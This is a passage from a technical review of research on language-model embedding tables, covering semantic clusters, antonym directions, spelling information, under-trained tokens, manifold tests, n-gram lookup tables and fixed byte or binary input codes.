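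Triple counts may have failed to improve word embeddings because pairs carry most of the useful information, or because the data is too sparse. A vocabulary of 25,000 words has 15.6 trillion ordered triples, several thousand times the number of words in the Wikipedia corpus that Karkada and colleagues used, so most triples never appear. A language model doesn't need a separate count for each triple, because its layers can treat similar combinations alike. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether combinations of words affect a language model's embedding table.

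## What has been found in the embedding tables of trained models?

If an embedding table reflects word co-occurrence, it should group words by topic and represent attributes such as gender as directions. Several researchers have looked for these patterns in trained tables and compared them with people's judgements about the same words. Others have looked for properties of a token's written form, such as length and spelling, which the model can learn only from context.

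### Clusters and word ratings

In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) ask whether a model's input embedding table stores information about each word's meaning, as a dictionary does, or whether the embeddings are placeholders and the layers supply all the meaning from the sentence. They used k-means to sort the 50,265 embeddings of RoBERTa-base, a 2019 model with vectors of 768 numbers, into 200 clusters. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest cluster centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats.

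They read through the clusters and judged that 67 grouped words by meaning, such as family relations, body parts, time zones, smells and Halloween figures like vampires. They set aside 74 others, mostly word fragments, symbols or versions of a single word. The words in many clusters also shared a part of speech, an ending such as "-ing" or capitalization.

People can easily find a theme in a cluster after seeing it, so Grindrod and Grindrod's second study used published lists of words that people had rated for pleasantness (valence), concreteness, taboo, the age at which people learn them, and iconicity, which is how much a word's form resembles its meaning. For each cluster, they counted the words in each band of ratings. They calculated how probable these counts would be for a random draw from all the rated words, then compared the result with 100,000 random draws of the same size.

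| Rating | Rated tokens | Clusters that differ from random draws |
|---|---|---|
| Concreteness | 12,334 | 60 |
| Age of learning | 10,574 | 36 |
| Valence | 8,751 | 27 |
| Iconicity | 8,909 | 9 |
| Taboo | 1,085 | 6 |

One cluster contains negative words such as "horrible" and "disgusting". Of its 340 rated words, 79 percent had a valence below 4, compared with 18 percent of all rated words. A few of the other results are unreliable, including those for two taboo clusters with only one rated word each. But the significance threshold was 5 in 100,000, so the 1,000 tests should produce only about one false positive in twenty repetitions of the study. They produced 138 positive results, so the embeddings cannot be arbitrary labels.

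Some of these clusters may not reflect meaning. Adverbs ending in "-ly" are rarely concrete, so a purely grammatical cluster could pass the concreteness test. The age at which people learn a word also depends on how common it is. Grindrod and Grindrod argue that grammar and word form alone couldn't plausibly produce such correlations. Their best evidence is valence, because "horrible" and "incredible" are both adjectives but belong to different clusters. Drawing the random words from the same part of speech and frequency range would have been a stricter test.

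RoBERTa's training also limits what we can conclude. The model learned to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, so its embeddings adapted to predicting earlier words as well as later ones. It also uses the same table for inputs and outputs. The clusters therefore don't show what information training on next-token prediction would store in a separate input table. Grindrod and Grindrod draw the broader conclusion that language models still require a store of word meanings. Their evidence shows that RoBERTa has one, but models with frozen random input vectors also learn, so the information doesn't have to be in the input table.

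### Human ratings and antonym directions

Kozlowski and colleagues studied models trained on next-token prediction, mainly Gemma 3 with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They compared the positions of 301 words on their 28 antonym scales with ratings from a survey of 1,750 people in the United States. About 24 people rated each word on each scale. On each scale, the embeddings and the ratings had a correlation between 0.3 and 0.7. Unrelated scores for this many words would rarely have a correlation above 0.12.

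Some of the rated words, such as "slow" and "calm", were probably also among the antonyms used to define the scales. Even in a random table, such a word would have a cosine of about 0.22 with its own scale's direction, so this overlap may raise the correlations somewhat, but it is unlikely to produce all of them.

Gemma 3 uses tied embeddings, but the results were similar, though somewhat weaker, for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Several of those models, including the 8B and 70B Llama models, have separate input tables.

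The scales are also correlated in the embedding table much as they are in people's judgements, where, for example, things rated as soft tend to be rated as kind. Kozlowski and colleagues calculated the correlation between every two scales, once from the survey and once from the embeddings of Gemma 3 12B. The two sets of correlations had a correlation of 0.82 with each other. Scales whose directions had a higher cosine were also ones that people treat as related.

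Psychologists have known since the 1950s that three factors summarise much of the variation in such ratings: good or bad, strong or weak, and active or passive. The first component in the Gemma tables also separated good from bad, and the third roughly separated active from calm. The second separated bland from vivid more than strong from weak, so the match with human judgements is only partial.

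Kozlowski and colleagues tested whether the overlap between directions is a side effect of fitting many features into a limited space. They whitened the table, which means they transformed it so that it varies equally in every direction and its coordinates are uncorrelated. This lowered the average correlation with human ratings by about 20 percent, so at least some of the overlap reflects how people use the words.

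### Moving a word along a scale

These correlations don't show that the model uses the directions, so Kozlowski and colleagues changed individual embeddings and measured the effect on the model's answers. They moved a word's vector along one scale by 0.35 times the vector's length, then rescaled it to its original length. They asked the model which of two antonyms it associated more with the word, and compared the probabilities of the two answers.

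Suppose that "winter" starts at right angles to both the beautiful–ugly and kind–cruel directions, and that these have a cosine of 0.3 with each other. After a step towards "beautiful", the cosine of "winter" with that direction is

$$\frac{0.35}{\sqrt{1+0.35^2}}\approx0.33 ,$$

and its cosine with the "kind" direction is $0.3\times0.33\approx0.10$. If the later layers read both attributes from these directions, the model should now associate winter more with kindness too.

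As predicted, the more closely two directions aligned, the more a step along one changed the model's answers about the other. For the most closely aligned scales, this side effect averaged about 10 percentage points in the smallest Gemma model and less in the larger ones.

The effect must come from how the layers process the changed input. The models share one table for input and output, so changing the embedding of "winter" also changes its output score. But Kozlowski and colleagues normalised the probabilities of the two antonyms to add up to 1, which cancels out the scores of all other tokens, including "winter". The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the model uses this information in its embeddings than the clusters or correlations are.

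### Countries and capitals

Shared attributes in co-occurrence counts can produce analogies like those that made word2vec famous. In a 2023 blog post, *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda looked for one in the embedding table of a language model with about 50,000 tokens. He averaged the difference between the embeddings of a country and its capital over some of the pairs in which both names are single tokens. This average direction explained 18.58 percent of the variance for countries he had left out, while a random vector explained 0.25 percent. The 18.58 percent is probably a squared cosine, which would make the cosine about 0.43.

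Nanda points out that a word2vec-style relationship should bring the figure closer to 100 percent. His measure also does not account for whether the differences have the same length, which an exact analogy would require.

The random vector is a weak baseline. The average difference is the mean of the capitals minus the mean of the countries, and it stays the same if we pair France with Rome and Italy with Paris. So the result may only show that capitals as a group lie in a certain direction from countries as a group. Repeating the measurement on mismatched pairs would show how much of the result depends on matching each country with its own capital.

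### Token length and the leading space

Nanda also used a linear regression to predict the number of characters in each token from its embedding. After he removed outliers, such as a token made of 512 spaces, the regression predicted length very accurately. Overfitting can't explain this, because a regression on random vectors would account for only about 1.5 percent of the variance with, for example, 50,000 tokens and 768 numbers per vector.

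Token length can help a model predict line breaks in fixed-width text, and the lengths of the tokens on a line are easy to add up if each embedding represents length along one direction. But comments on the post report different results on whether the direction matters. One commenter found that removing the direction from Pythia-70M's embeddings, or adding more of it, had little or no effect on the model's ability to predict line breaks in text whose lines are all about the same length. A reply described another model that became much more or less likely to end lines after 80 characters when the direction was changed.

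Both reports may be right, since the models and tasks were different. The person who replied suggested that several directions might represent length. Removing one direction also leaves the tokens distinguishable, so the first layers could still compute a token's length from its identity. A model doesn't necessarily get a property from the embedding just because we can easily read it there.

Nanda also found that embeddings strongly represent whether a token begins with a space. The distinction matters for prediction because the two kinds of token appear in different contexts even when their letters are the same. A token with a leading space starts a new word, while one without it often continues a word or follows punctuation. In Grindrod and Grindrod's clusters, "Michael" and "John" with a leading space are in a cluster of first names, and the same names without the space are in another.

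### How much spelling a table contains

In *Models In a Spelling Bee*, Itzhak and Levy trained a small character-level model to spell out whole tokens from their embeddings alone, a harder task than detecting whether a token contains a certain letter. They trained it on 32,000 tokens and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled 32.9 percent of the test tokens correctly from the embeddings of GPT-2 Medium, a next-token model, and 31.8 percent from those of RoBERTa-Large, but none from random vectors.

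Part of this success came from related words in the training set. When Itzhak and Levy removed each test token's closest neighbours and other forms of the same word from that set, the figure for GPT-2 fell to 16.5 percent. GloVe vectors, which come from co-occurrence counts rather than a language model, gave 1.6 percent under the same restriction, in a test on whole words.

Later work suggests that the best-known scores on the easier letter test are too high. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, argue that Kaushal and Mahowald's main scores, including 93.70 for GPT-J, apply only to the letter "z". In Kaushal and Mahowald's breakdown by letter, GPT-J scores 83 to 86 for the vowels "a", "e", "o" and "u". Sato and Sasano's probe reached 88.0 percent accuracy on GPT-J across all letters, where guessing would give 50 percent.

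This figure is still slightly inflated, because long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter. The embeddings contain information about length, which *Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models on Surface Information of Tokens* (2024) also tested with a nonlinear probe. Sato and Sasano therefore matched the length distributions of tokens with and without each letter, which lowered the accuracy to 84.0 percent for GPT-J, and from 79.4 to 75.5 percent for GPT-2.

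### Where the spelling comes from

Sato and Sasano also changed the training text to find out how spelling gets into the table. They trained small 12-layer next-token models on about 13 billion tokens of web text. In one altered version of the text, they replaced each word with a random string that stayed the same throughout, which kept the grammar and meaning but made the spelling arbitrary. In another, they replaced every letter at random each time it appeared. For each version, they trained one model with an ordinary tokenizer and one with whole words as tokens, then probed the embeddings.

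| Training text | Accuracy with an ordinary tokenizer | Accuracy with whole words as tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 66.7% | 61.2% |
| Fixed random string for each word | 53.8% | 50.0% |
| New random letters each time | 58.2% | 50.0% |

When the tokens were whole words, the probe did better than chance only on the original text. The information must therefore come from links between how words are spelled and how people use them, such as the "-ly" ending of many adverbs.

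An ordinary tokenizer adds information even when the letters are random. It starts with single letters and joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked list of rules. With Sato and Sasano's example rules, " abcd" becomes " a" and "bcd" if the rule that joins "b" and "c" ranks above the one that joins "c" and "d", and " ab" and "cd" if those two rules swap places. So which tokens appear next to each other depends on their letters.

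To isolate this effect, Sato and Sasano built a tokenizer whose vocabulary consists of every string of one to three letters, with and without a leading space. The probe reached 62.4 percent accuracy on random letters. When they replaced each token in the text with a random one of the same length, keeping any leading space, accuracy fell to 50.1 percent. The spelling information in the first model's table came entirely from which tokens appeared near each other, so it is a clear case of an embedding table recording context statistics.

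Kaushal and Mahowald had found related evidence with word2vec-style vectors. They split some words in unusual ways, for example "schematics" into "schema" and "tics" instead of its usual three pieces. Splitting 5 percent of the words this way raised the probe's score from 63.2 to 66.0, perhaps because the vectors had to reflect relations among more overlapping strings. At 50 percent, the score fell to 62.3, and they suggest this happened because each token then appeared too rarely in their small corpus.

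A model can spell tokens using information that its embedding table doesn't contain. When Hiraoka and Inui used a few examples to prompt Llama 3 8B to spell single tokens, it spelled 94.4 percent of the tokens completely correctly. The later letters were hard to recover from the embeddings, so much of the spelling must come from the model's layers.

Researchers disagree about whether putting spelling into the table in advance helps. Itzhak and Levy trained a RoBERTa-Large model whose initial embeddings already contained the spelling of most tokens. After 1,000 steps, its loss on held-out text stayed within 0.01 of the loss of a model with random initial embeddings. But *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that adding character-level structure to the embeddings improved models of several sizes, even on benchmarks that have little to do with spelling. Itzhak and Levy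 provided the spelling only as starting values, which training could overwrite, and they compared losses rather than benchmark scores.

### Tokens that the model hardly saw

Some tokens in a large embedding table rarely or never appear in training, because developers often build the tokenizer from different text than they use to train the model. These tokens can serve as a control group, since context has had little or no influence on their vectors.

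Land and Bartolo (2024) use this in *Fishing for Magikarp* to find such tokens. In an untied model, the input embedding of an unseen token stays at its starting value unless the optimiser applies weight decay, which shrinks weights slightly at every step. For example, with a learning rate of 0.0003 and a decay coefficient of 0.1, 100,000 steps would multiply the vector by about $e^{-3}$, or 0.05. In a model trained with weight decay, an unusually short input vector therefore suggests that the token had little training.

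Land and Bartolo checked this on OLMo 1.7 7B, whose developers gave them the training counts for every token. The length of a token's input vector correlated strongly with its count, from tokens that never appeared to the most common ones. In the output table, the vectors of unseen tokens all receive the same updates during training. The closer a vector was to their average direction, the less often its token had appeared.

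They also tested the tokens with prompts that ask a model to repeat a string. For a typical model, between 0.1 and 1 percent of the vocabulary failed, meaning the model gave the right token a probability below 1 percent on every prompt.

The best comparison is between GPT-2 and two models that use its tokenizer but were trained on different text, GPT-J and Phi-2. The token " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username, failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but was not among the failures in GPT-2. The string and its place in the vocabulary are the same in all three models, which suggests that the training text made the difference.

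Unseen tokens can also make lists of neighbours misleading, because in an output or tied table they lie close together even though their strings are unrelated. *MUTANT* (2025) used this closeness to find real tokens that were likely to be under-trained in models with tied embeddings. It added dummy tokens that never appeared in the training text, averaged their vectors after training and looked for real tokens near that average.

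More recent detection methods don't rely on such patterns in the table. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes one that searches for tokens after which the model's predictions are most uncertain.

The control group shows that a vector's length and general direction depend on how often the model saw its token, but not how many occurrences a token needs before its neighbours make sense. Researchers could find that number by measuring how well embeddings match context statistics after different numbers of occurrences in training.

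### Does the table form a smooth surface?

Many theories assume that embeddings lie on or near a manifold, a smooth surface that looks flat close up and has the same number of dimensions everywhere. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested this on the input tables of four next-token models by counting how many tokens lie within a distance $r$ of a given token. On a smooth surface with $D$ dimensions and evenly spread tokens, the count $N$ grows as

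$$N(r)\propto r^{D},\qquad \log N(r)=D\log r+\text{constant}.$$

Doubling the distance $r$ would multiply the count $N$ by 4 on a two-dimensional surface and by 1,024 on a ten-dimensional one. The slope of $\log N$ against $\log r$ therefore gives the dimension. If the slope changes significantly near a token, the test rejects the hypothesis that the surface is smooth there.

Robinson and colleagues also tested a looser model, called a fiber bundle. A long, narrow ribbon is a simple example, since it looks two-dimensional close up and one-dimensional from further away. Under this model, the slope can therefore fall as the distance grows, but not rise.

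| Model | Tokens | Reject a smooth surface | Reject a fiber bundle (short range, long range) | Median dimension (short range, long range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12, 7 | 389, 14 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0, 1 | 4,096, 11 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1, 2 | 48, 6 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0, 0 | 108, 5 |

The test rejects the hypothesis of a smooth surface for only about one token in a thousand. The significance threshold was also 0.001, so without a correction for testing every token, chance alone would produce about 50 rejections in GPT-2 and 32 in Mistral. Robinson and colleagues state that their p-values account for multiple testing, and the smallest for GPT-2 is about 0.00000003. If they applied the threshold to the corrected values, chance can't explain the number of rejections.

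They also argue that the estimated dimension varies too much between tokens for the whole table to be one manifold. In Mistral, for example, a quarter of the short-range estimates were 9 or lower and a quarter were 220 or higher. Dimension is hard to estimate from so few points in so many dimensions. Llemma's median estimate of 4,096 equals the number of components in its vectors, so it may reflect a limit of the method rather than the true dimension.

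Even a reliable rejection would rule out only surfaces with limited curvature, because a smooth curve can pass through any finite set of points if it bends sharply enough. Robinson and colleagues estimated the limit from plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that a more sharply curved surface might still fit. The test also doesn't identify what structure the table has instead, and a token that passes may still lie in an irregular region.

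The result is a problem for methods that measure distances along an assumed surface or assign one dimension to the whole table. It isn't evidence against the idea that embeddings encode context statistics. A table with tight clusters, a ring of months and a group of barely trained tokens would probably fail the test, because the density of tokens changes abruptly at the edges of such groups.

Robinson and colleagues suggest that some irregularities come from words with several meanings, such as "monitor", which can be a noun or a verb. But many common English words have several meanings, so this could explain the irregularities only if the flagged tokens are ambiguous more often than other tokens of similar frequency. In Pythia, nearly all the flagged tokens are word fragments or short meaningless strings, so how often they appeared in training is also worth checking.

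Robinson and colleagues also predict in their abstract that models respond less consistently to prompts that contain flagged tokens. They base this on a theorem that irregularities in the table carry over into the output of a "generic" transformer if the output is long enough. Given the short-range dimension for Mistral, 97 tokens would be enough. A trained transformer may not be generic in this sense, and Robinson and colleagues leave experiments on how much the responses vary to future work.

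## What do the embeddings leave to later layers?

"Bank" has the same embedding whether the text is about rivers or loans, so training can only fit that embedding to an average of the word's uses. The result may be close to a weighted sum of one vector per sense. The best prediction the direct path can make after "bank" is therefore a mixture of what follows each sense.

Suppose the two senses of "bank" never share a next token. If half the uses are financial, predicting the next token from the mixture of senses gives an average loss one bit higher per occurrence than predicting it with knowledge of the sense. If 90 percent are financial, the average loss is 0.47 bits higher. Only the later layers can reduce this extra loss.

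### "Bank" in two sentences

In the sentences "She swam to the river bank" and "She drove to the savings bank", the residual stream at "bank" starts with the same vector. The first attention step computes a query from this vector and compares it with a key from each earlier position to set how much to copy from there. The query is therefore the same in both sentences, and the embedding of "bank" helps determine which kinds of words the first layer copies from. The copied information differs because one sentence contains "river" and the other "savings".

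As a toy example, let the embedding of "bank" be (2, 2), where the first number stands for money and the second for water. Attention at "bank" puts half its weight on the previous word, which supplies (−2, 2) for "river" and (2, −2) for "savings". The other words supply nothing. Adding the result to the embedding gives (1, 3) after "river" and (3, 1) after "savings", so the cosine similarity between the two vectors falls from 1 to 0.6.

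This only works if the informative word comes first. In "The bank by the river was muddy", the vector at "bank" can't depend on "river" in any layer, because "river" comes later. The model has to combine the two words at positions after "river".

### Names that span several tokens

Names often have the opposite problem, because one thing is spread across several embeddings. No single row in the table represents Diana, Princess of Wales, and the row for "Wales" is also used everywhere else the word appears.

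Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, reproduce an example from a 2024 study by Ghandeharioun and colleagues. That study took the vector at "Wales" after each successive layer, inserted it into a separate prompt and had the model describe it. With the vectors from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom, and with the third layer's, a country in Europe. The fourth layer's vector produced a title for queens and female sovereigns, and the fifth layer's produced the title of the Prince of Wales's wife. The model did not describe Diana, Princess of Wales, until it was given the sixth layer's vector.

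A single attention step can reach all the words of the name, so distance alone doesn't explain why this took six layers. The layers also have to turn the words into a representation of one particular person. But the inserted vector passes through further layers in the second prompt, and some of the description may come from those layers. This example covers only one name, and other names may take more or fewer layers.

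### How long the token stays readable

The input embedding remains part of the residual stream, but the layers' outputs can cancel it or become so large that a probe can no longer find it.

*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measures how well linear probes can identify the input token at a position from the vector there at each layer. Each layer has its own probe, which transforms the vector and predicts the token whose input embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the result. The paper tests models from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families and two models trained to produce sentence embeddings. The probes identified tokens very well in the earliest layers and worst around the middle of the network. Accuracy partly recovered in later layers and fell again near the end.

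The last drop makes sense because the final hidden state has to predict the next token, and the loss doesn't directly reward keeping the current one. At the low point in the middle, the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't recover.

Rizwan and colleagues also tested whether sentence vectors reflect meaning or shared words. Each test has three sentences, for example:

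- "The small dog sleeps beside a large cat."
- "A big cat has a little dog asleep next to it."
- "The large dog sleeps beside a small cat."

The first two sentences mean the same thing, while the third uses exactly the same words as the first but has a different meaning. A model passes if the vectors of the first two are closer to each other than either is to the third. Random vectors would pass a third of the time. Averaging the input embeddings must fail on this example, because the first and third sentences have identical averages and only the layers can separate them.

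The general-purpose models failed most often in the middle layers, where tokens were also hardest to identify. They did better in later layers but still made many errors on the harder of two test sets. The sentence-embedding models were nearly perfect on the easier set, in which a name changed, but struggled when only an attribute or a relation between two objects changed.

Rizwan and colleagues attribute these errors to the influence of shared words, but the sentences also share most of their meaning. A vector that mainly represents a dog sleeping beside a cat would fail the example above even if it encoded none of the exact words.

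Another of their experiments better separates the effect of wording from that of meaning. They edited a model's weights to change one fact, then asked about unrelated facts, using wording either similar to the edit or different from it. The model's most probable next token changed for 56.6 percent of the similarly worded prompts and 49.3 percent of the others. Similar wording therefore made unwanted changes more common, but it doesn't account for most of them.

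As a token passes through the layers, it may lose its neighbours from the embedding table sooner than its identity. Shravan looked at the ten nearest neighbours of 48 words in a 124-million-parameter model with the GPT-2 architecture. In the embedding table, 28 percent of the neighbours belonged to the same word family, as "nation" and "national" do, compared with 27 percent after the first layer and 16 percent after the second. The neighbours of "nation" included "world" and "population" in the table, but "gamer" and "Blackhawks" after two layers. These results come from one small model, and larger ones may behave differently.

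### Tables for short sequences

If the layers use part of their capacity to assemble common names and phrases, a model could instead store vectors for short token sequences, called n-grams. Storing one for every n-gram is difficult because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10 billion pairs.

*Over-Tokenized Transformer* (2025) sums the embeddings of the current token, the pair of tokens ending in it, and longer sequences up to a chosen length, and uses the result as the input vector. The models improved consistently as the table of these n-gram embeddings grew. SCONE, the method in *Scaling Embedding Layers in Language Models* (2025), learns the n-gram vectors with a separate model and stores them, so the main model only looks them up. This adds no computation when the model is in use, but Cheng and colleagues point out that it requires extra computation during training.

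Cheng and colleagues provide the clearest comparison at equal compute. Their module, Engram, looks up the last two and the last three tokens at each position. It first gives variants such as "Apple" and " apple" the same ID, which shrinks a vocabulary of 128,000 by 23 percent. A hash function, a fixed arithmetic rule, then converts each n-gram into a row number. Unrelated n-grams can get the same row number, so Engram uses eight hash functions for each n-gram length, each with its own table, and joins the 16 resulting rows into one vector $e$.

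This vector is as independent of the wider context as an ordinary embedding. "Princess of Wales" always retrieves the same one, whether the text is about Diana or a later princess, and "Diana" itself is too far back to be part of a three-token lookup. Engram therefore compares $e$ with the current residual-stream vector $h$ to decide how much of it to add:

$$\alpha=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\mathrm{norm}(h)\cdot\mathrm{norm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt d}\right),\qquad \text{addition}=\alpha\,W_V e .$$

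Here $W_K$ and $W_V$ are learned matrices, $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and "norm" rescales a vector to length $\sqrt d$ (leaving aside its learned weights). The fraction is then $\sqrt d$ times the cosine between the two vectors. With $d=2560$, a cosine of 0.05 gives an $\alpha$ of 0.93, and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. A small disagreement with the context is thus enough to suppress most of the stored vector. (A short convolution then also mixes in the results from a few earlier positions.)

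Cheng and colleagues compared Engram with a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many alternative feed-forward networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Both models had 26.7 billion parameters, used 3.8 billion per token and were trained on the same 262 billion tokens. The Engram model had 55 selectable experts per layer instead of 72, to make room for 5.7 billion parameters of n-gram tables.

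| Measure | Experts only | With Engram |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on held-out text | 1.634 | 1.622 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4% | 60.4% |
| BBH (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% |
| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 48.8% | 50.7% |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 19.2% | 19.4% |

The difference in loss corresponds to a perplexity (the exponential of the loss) about 1.2 percent lower. A larger version, with 18.5 billion parameters in its n-gram tables, lowered the loss further, to 1.610. In smaller experiments with a fixed total number of parameters, results were best when the tables had 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any one token and the experts had the rest.

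Surprisingly, a lookup table helped more with reasoning than with factual recall. Cheng and colleagues suggest that with the table, the early layers don't have to assemble phrases, which leaves more layers for other work. In support, they found that the vectors after layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those after about layer 12 of the other model. They measured this on the last tokens of names, where the lookup should help most, so the gain in depth may be smaller for other text.

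Cheng and colleagues also tried a single Engram module at each layer of a smaller model. Layer 2 worked best, lowering the loss from 1.808 without Engram to 1.770. Layer 1 did worse, which they attribute to the vector $h$ not yet containing enough context to determine whether the stored vector fits. When they instead averaged n-gram vectors into the input embedding, as *Over-Tokenized Transformer* does, the model gained much less from the same amount of storage.

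These results suggest that single-token tables leave out useful information that doesn't depend on the wider context. An ordinary model's layers recover most of it, since the difference in loss is small at the same total size. Larger tables make this more efficient, but the model still needs attention to determine which meaning applies.

### What trained tables group together

N-gram tables reduce the work left to the layers. Replacing the learned embedding table with fixed vectors increases it, because the layers must then build whatever structure the model needs. In Yao and colleagues' modular addition task, fixed random vectors did better than trainable ones at first, but language is a harder test of fixed embeddings.

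Before trying this, Shravan examined what a model would lose. The nearest-neighbour test that found only variants of "run" in DeepSeek-V3 covered 20 words, such as "computer" and "nation", in six trained models with 135 million to 671 billion parameters. On average, 46 percent of a word's five nearest neighbours were typographic variants of it, with a range from 35 percent in DeepSeek-V3 to 55 percent in Gemma 3 1B. Some longer words consist of several tokens, which distorts their results. The average was 68 percent for the two word groups without this problem.

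Shravan concludes that trained embedding tables group typographic variants but not related forms such as "run" and "running". The first claim is well supported, but the probe's five nearest neighbours are too few to establish the second. A vocabulary can easily contain five variants of "run", so the probe would miss "running" if it were the sixth-nearest token.

The grouping is useful to the model. If the vectors of "Run" and " run" were unrelated, the layers would have to learn separately that both are the same word. Engram addresses the same problem with a hand-written rule that merges such variants before the lookup.

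### Embeddings from bytes

Shravan's replacement, called Kronecker embeddings, describes a token by its bytes, the numbers that computers use to store characters. Each token's code has 4,096 entries, one for every combination of 256 byte values and 16 positions. For a token with $L$ bytes, the $L$ entries that match its bytes and their positions are $1/\sqrt L$, and the rest are 0. The tokens "run" and "runs" share three bytes at the same positions, so the cosine between their codes is $3/\sqrt{3\times4}\approx0.87$. The cosine between the codes for "run" and "RUN" is 0, because upper- and lower-case letters have different byte values.

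The model rescales the code, then multiplies it by a learned matrix to get a vector of the usual size. Training still shapes the input vectors through this matrix, but it can't change one token's vector without changing the vectors of other tokens that share its bytes.

Shravan trained the 124-million-parameter architecture on 2.5 billion tokens of educational web text, three times with byte codes and three times with a learned table. The average loss on held-out text was 3.295 with byte codes and 3.378 with the learned table, and the byte-code runs had lower loss at every checkpoint in all three pairs. They reached the learned table's final loss in about 30 percent fewer training steps.

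Another difference is that the learned table was tied, while the byte-code model had a separate output table and 3.1 million more trainable parameters. Lopardo and colleagues' results suggest that tying makes the input vectors less useful to the early layers, so the byte-code model's advantage could come from the separate output table, the bytes or both. Shravan acknowledges that the experiment lacks a comparison with an untied learned table, which would settle the question.

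Even if the advantage is real, byte codes supply spelling information that a learned table has to pick up from context, so they aren't arbitrary labels. The spelling information seems to help with misspelled words. When Shravan introduced a typo into each of 110 prompts, the most probable next token stayed the same for 61 prompts with byte codes and 52 with the learned table. This comparison used only one of the three pairs of models.

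### Embeddings from pictures and ID numbers

Andrey Bochkov has gone further in three papers by making the input vectors entirely fixed. In *Emergent Semantics Beyond Token Embeddings*, Bochkov rendered each token in a standard font, resized the image to 32 by 32 pixels and used principal component analysis to turn it into a vector. Tokens of similar length ended up close together, regardless of meaning.

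Bochkov trained models of 0.2 to 0.5 billion parameters on about 9 billion tokens. A 0.5-billion-parameter model with frozen picture vectors had nearly the same training loss curve as a model with a trainable table. On MMLU, the frozen model scored 22.29 percent and the trainable one 11.37 percent. Random guessing among the four options would give 25 percent, so neither model showed any knowledge of the answers. Bochkov claims the difference shows that frozen embeddings lead to better reasoning, but it may only reflect how often each model gave a valid answer.

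Training took 5 to 10 times as long with random noise instead of pictures. This suggests that the picture vectors helped by letting the model treat tokens with similar spellings alike. So the loss curves show that an embedding table doesn't need to be learned, but its structure may still matter.

*Language Models Without a Trainable Input Embedding Table* replaces the learned table with fixed 16-bit codes, which are just the binary digits of each token's ID. The model with a learned table had 537 million parameters, and those with fixed codes had 470 million. Over three runs each, the average perplexity on held-out text was 2.44 for the learned table and 2.36 for the binary codes. A third version, which scrambled the codes with a fixed rule and trained on slightly less text, reached 2.39. Perplexity varied by almost 5 percent between runs of the same version, so the differences may be due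 to chance, but the fixed codes did not visibly worsen perplexity here.

The tokenizer may explain why, since it reserves many IDs for single Unicode characters. Two similar tokenizers in Bochkov's picture paper average 1.7 and 2.3 characters per token in English, compared with 4.1 for GPT-2. There is less to record in an embedding table about fragments that short, because a letter such as "r" occurs in almost every context. If the IDs follow Unicode's numbering, the codes also contain some useful structure, because the upper- and lowercase forms of each English letter differ in a single binary digit.

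### The cost at 1.7 billion parameters

Bochkov's third paper, *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, is a better test because it uses larger models and an ordinary tokenizer with 49,152 tokens. Each model uses vectors of 2,048 numbers and made 100 billion next-token predictions during training. The fixed versions repeat the 16-digit code 128 times to fill the input vector.

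The table below shows three benchmarks on which the models did clearly better than chance. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible of four continuations. In LAMBADA, it predicts the last word of a passage, and in PIQA, it picks the better of two solutions to a practical problem.

| Input vectors | Trainable parameters | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | PIQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 1.81 billion | 57.8% | 47.7% | 72.7% |
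| Binary codes | 1.71 billion | 52.4% | 42.8% | 70.5% |
| Scrambled binary codes | 1.71 billion | 51.4% | 42.3% | 71.2% |
| Binary codes, one extra layer | 1.78 billion | 52.9% | 42.9% | 70.5% |
| Binary codes, rescaled | 1.71 billion | 53.3% | 44.5% | 71.5% |
| Learned table after 48 billion targets | 1.81 billion | 54.2% | 43.4% | 71.6% |

The models with fixed codes learned a good deal of language, so a learned input table isn't necessary, but the last row shows how much it helps. After less than half the training, the model with a learned table scored higher on HellaSwag than any of the fixed-code models did at the end. It also beat three of the four on LAMBADA and about matched the best of them on PIQA. On these measures, giving up the learned table lowered scores roughly as much as halving the training. The real effect may be larger, because the learning rate was still fairly high at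 the halfway point, and a run planned to end there would probably have scored better.

Bochkov trained each version only once, so some of the smaller differences in the table may be noise. The gap between learned and fixed vectors is more reliable, because it appeared on HellaSwag and LAMBADA at both checkpoints and for all four kinds of code.

The smaller number of parameters doesn't explain most of the gap. The extra layer restored about two thirds of the parameters lost with the table, but it hardly changed the HellaSwag or LAMBADA scores. The scale of the vectors explains some of the gap, since rescaling them raised the LAMBADA score by 1.8 points. A code with eight ones has a length of 32 before rescaling and 0.9 after, which is about the length of the vectors in a learned table at the start of training.

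Another likely cause is that the codes have only 16 independent dimensions. If the digits were random, the cosines between unrelated tokens would have a standard deviation of 0.25 after subtracting the mean, compared with 0.02 for random vectors that use all 2,048 dimensions. Many unrelated tokens therefore start with similar vectors. A learned table avoids this and also groups tokens with similar uses, so the experiment can't show which advantage matters more. Bochkov suggests comparing the codes with frozen random vectors, but hasn't yet done so at this scale.

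A model with fixed codes can still build something like a learned embedding table in its first feed-forward part. Im and colleagues found signs of this even in Pythia, which already has a learned table. In Bochkov's models, this part has 50.3 million weights, exactly half as many as the learned table. All tokens share these weights, so the part can't adjust each token's vector independently as a table can. Any capacity it uses to build embeddings is also unavailable for other work.

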